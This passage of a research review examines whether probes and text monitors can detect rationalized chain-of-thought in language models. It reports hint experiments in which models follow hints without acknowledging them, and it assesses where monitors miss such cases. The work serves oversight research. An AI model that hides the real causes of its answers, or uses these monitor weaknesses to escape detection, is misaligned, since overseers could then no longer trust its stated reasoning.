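Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found nearly the opposite. They had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent, for example after the group had accepted an incorrect deadline. Before the model began reasoning, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664. A simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, and the difference between the two was well within the uncertainty. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three-quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

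The word classifier is a text-only baseline that shows how well someone could predict the model's decision without looking inside the model. Suppose a researcher gives a model 50 prompts that list a suitable tool and 50 that don't. The model calls a tool in 48 of the first group and 3 of the second. Someone who predicts a tool call whenever the prompt lists a suitable tool, and no call otherwise, will be right about 95 of the 100 decisions. A probe that is right 95% of the time may therefore have detected only whether a suitable tool is listed.

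This makes the high AUCs in the other two experiments harder to interpret. One of the anachronism questions describes a soldier at Iwo Jima talking into his iPhone, and a classifier could learn from the word "iPhone" alone that the answer is probably "yes". Cox and colleagues report no text-only baseline, and Esakkiraja and colleagues include none in their main results. The BFCL test also draws its prompts from two collections, one where a tool fits and one where none does, so a probe could exploit any difference in style between them. Mendi and Bent found that a similar mixture inflated their early readings until they compared conversations of the same kind.

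They also had a good check that their probes could detect an early decision. They fine-tuned a version of the model to decide immediately, without reasoning, and the probe's AUC at the end of the prompt was then 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only baseline. The low reading for the reasoning version is therefore unlikely to be a general failure of the method. That low reading may not hold for every conversation, though, because the main test used short reconstructed contexts, and on full conversations the probe found a modest early signal beyond the baseline. The final 0.976 is also hard to interpret, because by then the probe could be detecting the decision from the text the model had just written.

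Even if a probe on the model's states at the end of the prompt predicts the final answer better than a text-only baseline, that doesn't prove the model has already committed to the answer. The model computes those states from the prompt alone, so a good enough text classifier could predict anything the probe can. Beating a classifier that uses word counts shows only that the model has extracted something that word counts miss. The states are also the same each time the model starts on the same prompt, so if 70 of 100 traces end on 43 and 30 on 41, no probe at that point can tell which answer a given trace will reach. Even if all 100 end on 43, the model may have needed the reasoning to get there, as in a long addition that it always gets right.

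The deletion test also needs a control. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Replacing the second half of its reasoning with neutral filler changed more decisions than cutting it off. When Mendi and Bent accounted for this, the content of the reasoning still had a modest effect on the decisions. If an answer changes after deletion, it may therefore be because the model needs to be in its reasoning mode, rather than because it relied on the argument.

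### Hint experiments

Researchers can learn what caused an answer if they supply the cause themselves. In a hint experiment, a model answers a question once as written and once with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the researchers attribute the switch to the hint and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that models followed cues such as an expert's supposed opinion, or a pattern in the position of correct answers, without mentioning them in the reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned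 it, so a long trace isn't evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among hint types, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that presented the suggested option as the model's own earlier answer. These rates depend partly on the method used to decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

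*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a monitor that reads only the final response would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint. In another 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the response acknowledged the hint. Only those cases would require access to the model's activations.

When a model changes its answer after being given a hint, the hint may not be the cause. In one experiment, Angdembay and colleagues selected problems that a model had answered wrongly without a hint and correctly with one. The hint gave the answer, but the model didn't mention it. When the model tried these problems again without the hint, it solved 59% of them, so many of the apparent switches may have been luck. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but if two answers are almost equally likely, any small change to the prompt can change which one the model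 gives. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint would show how often that happens.

### Probes compared with monitors that read the text

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used hints to train probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They hinted at each option of a multiple-choice question in turn. They labeled a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway, and resistant if it kept a different answer. They dropped responses that mentioned an expert's hint or a hint hidden in the prompt's metadata.

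When a model gives the hinted answer, its response may be motivated or aligned. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning distinguished the two better than GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the hint, the full reasoning and the answer. The advantage was clear for Qwen and Gemma but smaller for Llama. Probes applied before any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. In a separate test, probes applied before the reasoning distinguished motivated responses from all others, including resistant ones, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.82.

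Some of this success may come from recognizing questions on which the model is easily swayed. Suppose a model ignores every hint on half of a set of four-option questions and follows every hint on the other half. Each question in the first half then produces one aligned and three resistant responses, while each question in the second half produces one aligned and three motivated responses. A classifier given only which half a question belongs to would separate motivated from aligned responses with an AUC of 0.75, and motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 0.90. Real questions don't divide so neatly, but Mirtaheri and Belkin don't report how well the question alone predicts the label.

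They also trained probes to identify the hinted option. In one example from Qwen, the probes' accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, near chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% at the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer. However, the option was also easy to identify at the end of many traces that didn't follow the hint, so the model can evidently retain the hint without following it.

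The comparison with GPT-5-nano favours the probes, because they learned from thousands of labelled examples while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, made a fairer comparison by also training a text monitor on the labels. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to rely on hints that gave the correct answer, then tested each monitor on datasets it hadn't been trained on. These are the AUCs for the version of the model that reasons in text.

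| Monitor | Mathematics | Social situations |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only whether the answer matches the hint | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Language model with instructions, reads the text | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Trained language model, reads the text | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Trained probe, reads activations | 0.91 | 0.76 |

In mathematics, the text revealed reliance on the hint nearly as well as the activations did. On the original mathematics problems, the last calculation contradicted the answer in 79% of the responses that relied on the hint, but in only 4% of the others. In the egg problem, a response that relied on the hint might calculate 46 − 5 = 41 and then answer 43, because the hint gave 43. Such contradictions were rarer on the question-answering task, where a model can find plausible support for almost any option. Probes therefore seem most useful when plausible reasoning can support more than one answer.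 But these results come from a single small model that the researchers had trained to follow hints, and reliance on hints may show up differently in larger models.

### What a detector would have to show

There is not yet enough evidence that any of these detectors can tell rationalization from reasoning in ordinary use. A convincing test would start with traces whose causes are known. Human labels alone can't establish those causes, because annotators see only the text. Researchers could instead sample each question many times with and without a hint, and keep the questions on which the model usually gives the hinted answer with the hint but rarely without it. Suppose the hint points to 41, and the model answers 41 in 95% of traces with the hint and 2% without it. By the formula that Bürger and colleagues used for medical diagnoses, the hint influenced at least 98% of the hinted traces that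 ended on 41. For comparison, researchers would also need questions on which the model gives the hinted answer equally often with and without the hint.

The rationalized and ordinary traces would also have to come from equally difficult questions. Angdembay and colleagues measured how much this matters in their hint experiment. Their probes had AUCs of 0.752 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.835 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but probes that saw only the question already reached 0.646 and 0.664. Differences in correctness can mislead in the same way. In the human-labelled traces, 69% of the unfaithful ones had wrong answers, so predicting unfaithfulness from wrong answers alone gave an AUC of 0.70. A language model that judged the text reached 0.78 overall, with 0.83 among correct answers and only 0.68 among wrong ones.

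An AUC also doesn't measure how many ordinary traces a detector would wrongly flag. Suppose the scores of rationalized and ordinary traces follow bell curves of the same width, and the detector may flag only 1% of ordinary traces. A detector with an AUC of 0.82, the highest early reading that Mirtaheri and Belkin report, would then catch about 15% of rationalized traces, and one with an AUC of 0.91 would catch about 33%. If 50 of 1,000 traces were rationalized, the first detector would find about eight of them and wrongly flag nine or ten others. Developers need the false-positive rate at the threshold they intend to use, measured on traces like those the detector will meet.

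Finally, a detector has to work on tasks and causes it wasn't trained on. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would acknowledge a hint. Their AUCs were between 0.71 and 0.98 on MMLU, but only 0.57 to 0.60 when the researchers pooled different hints and datasets. These figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each probe's layer by its test results. Ferreira and colleagues tested a probe on a version of their model that reasons in internal states instead of text, and the probe's AUC fell by 0.25, to 0.53, on a new question-answering dataset.

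Probes trained on artificial examples of rationalization may not transfer at all. Angdembay and colleagues told models to justify an answer they had been given, and probes could recognize the resulting traces in all seven models tested. But on Llama's human-labelled traces with wrong answers, these probes had an average AUC across layers of 0.431, slightly below chance. Probes trained on unacknowledged hints did better, at 0.616. A probe given only the question reached 0.413, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain the transfer. The same procedure gave only 0.484 for Qwen, however, and transfer to traces with correct answers was not significant for either model.
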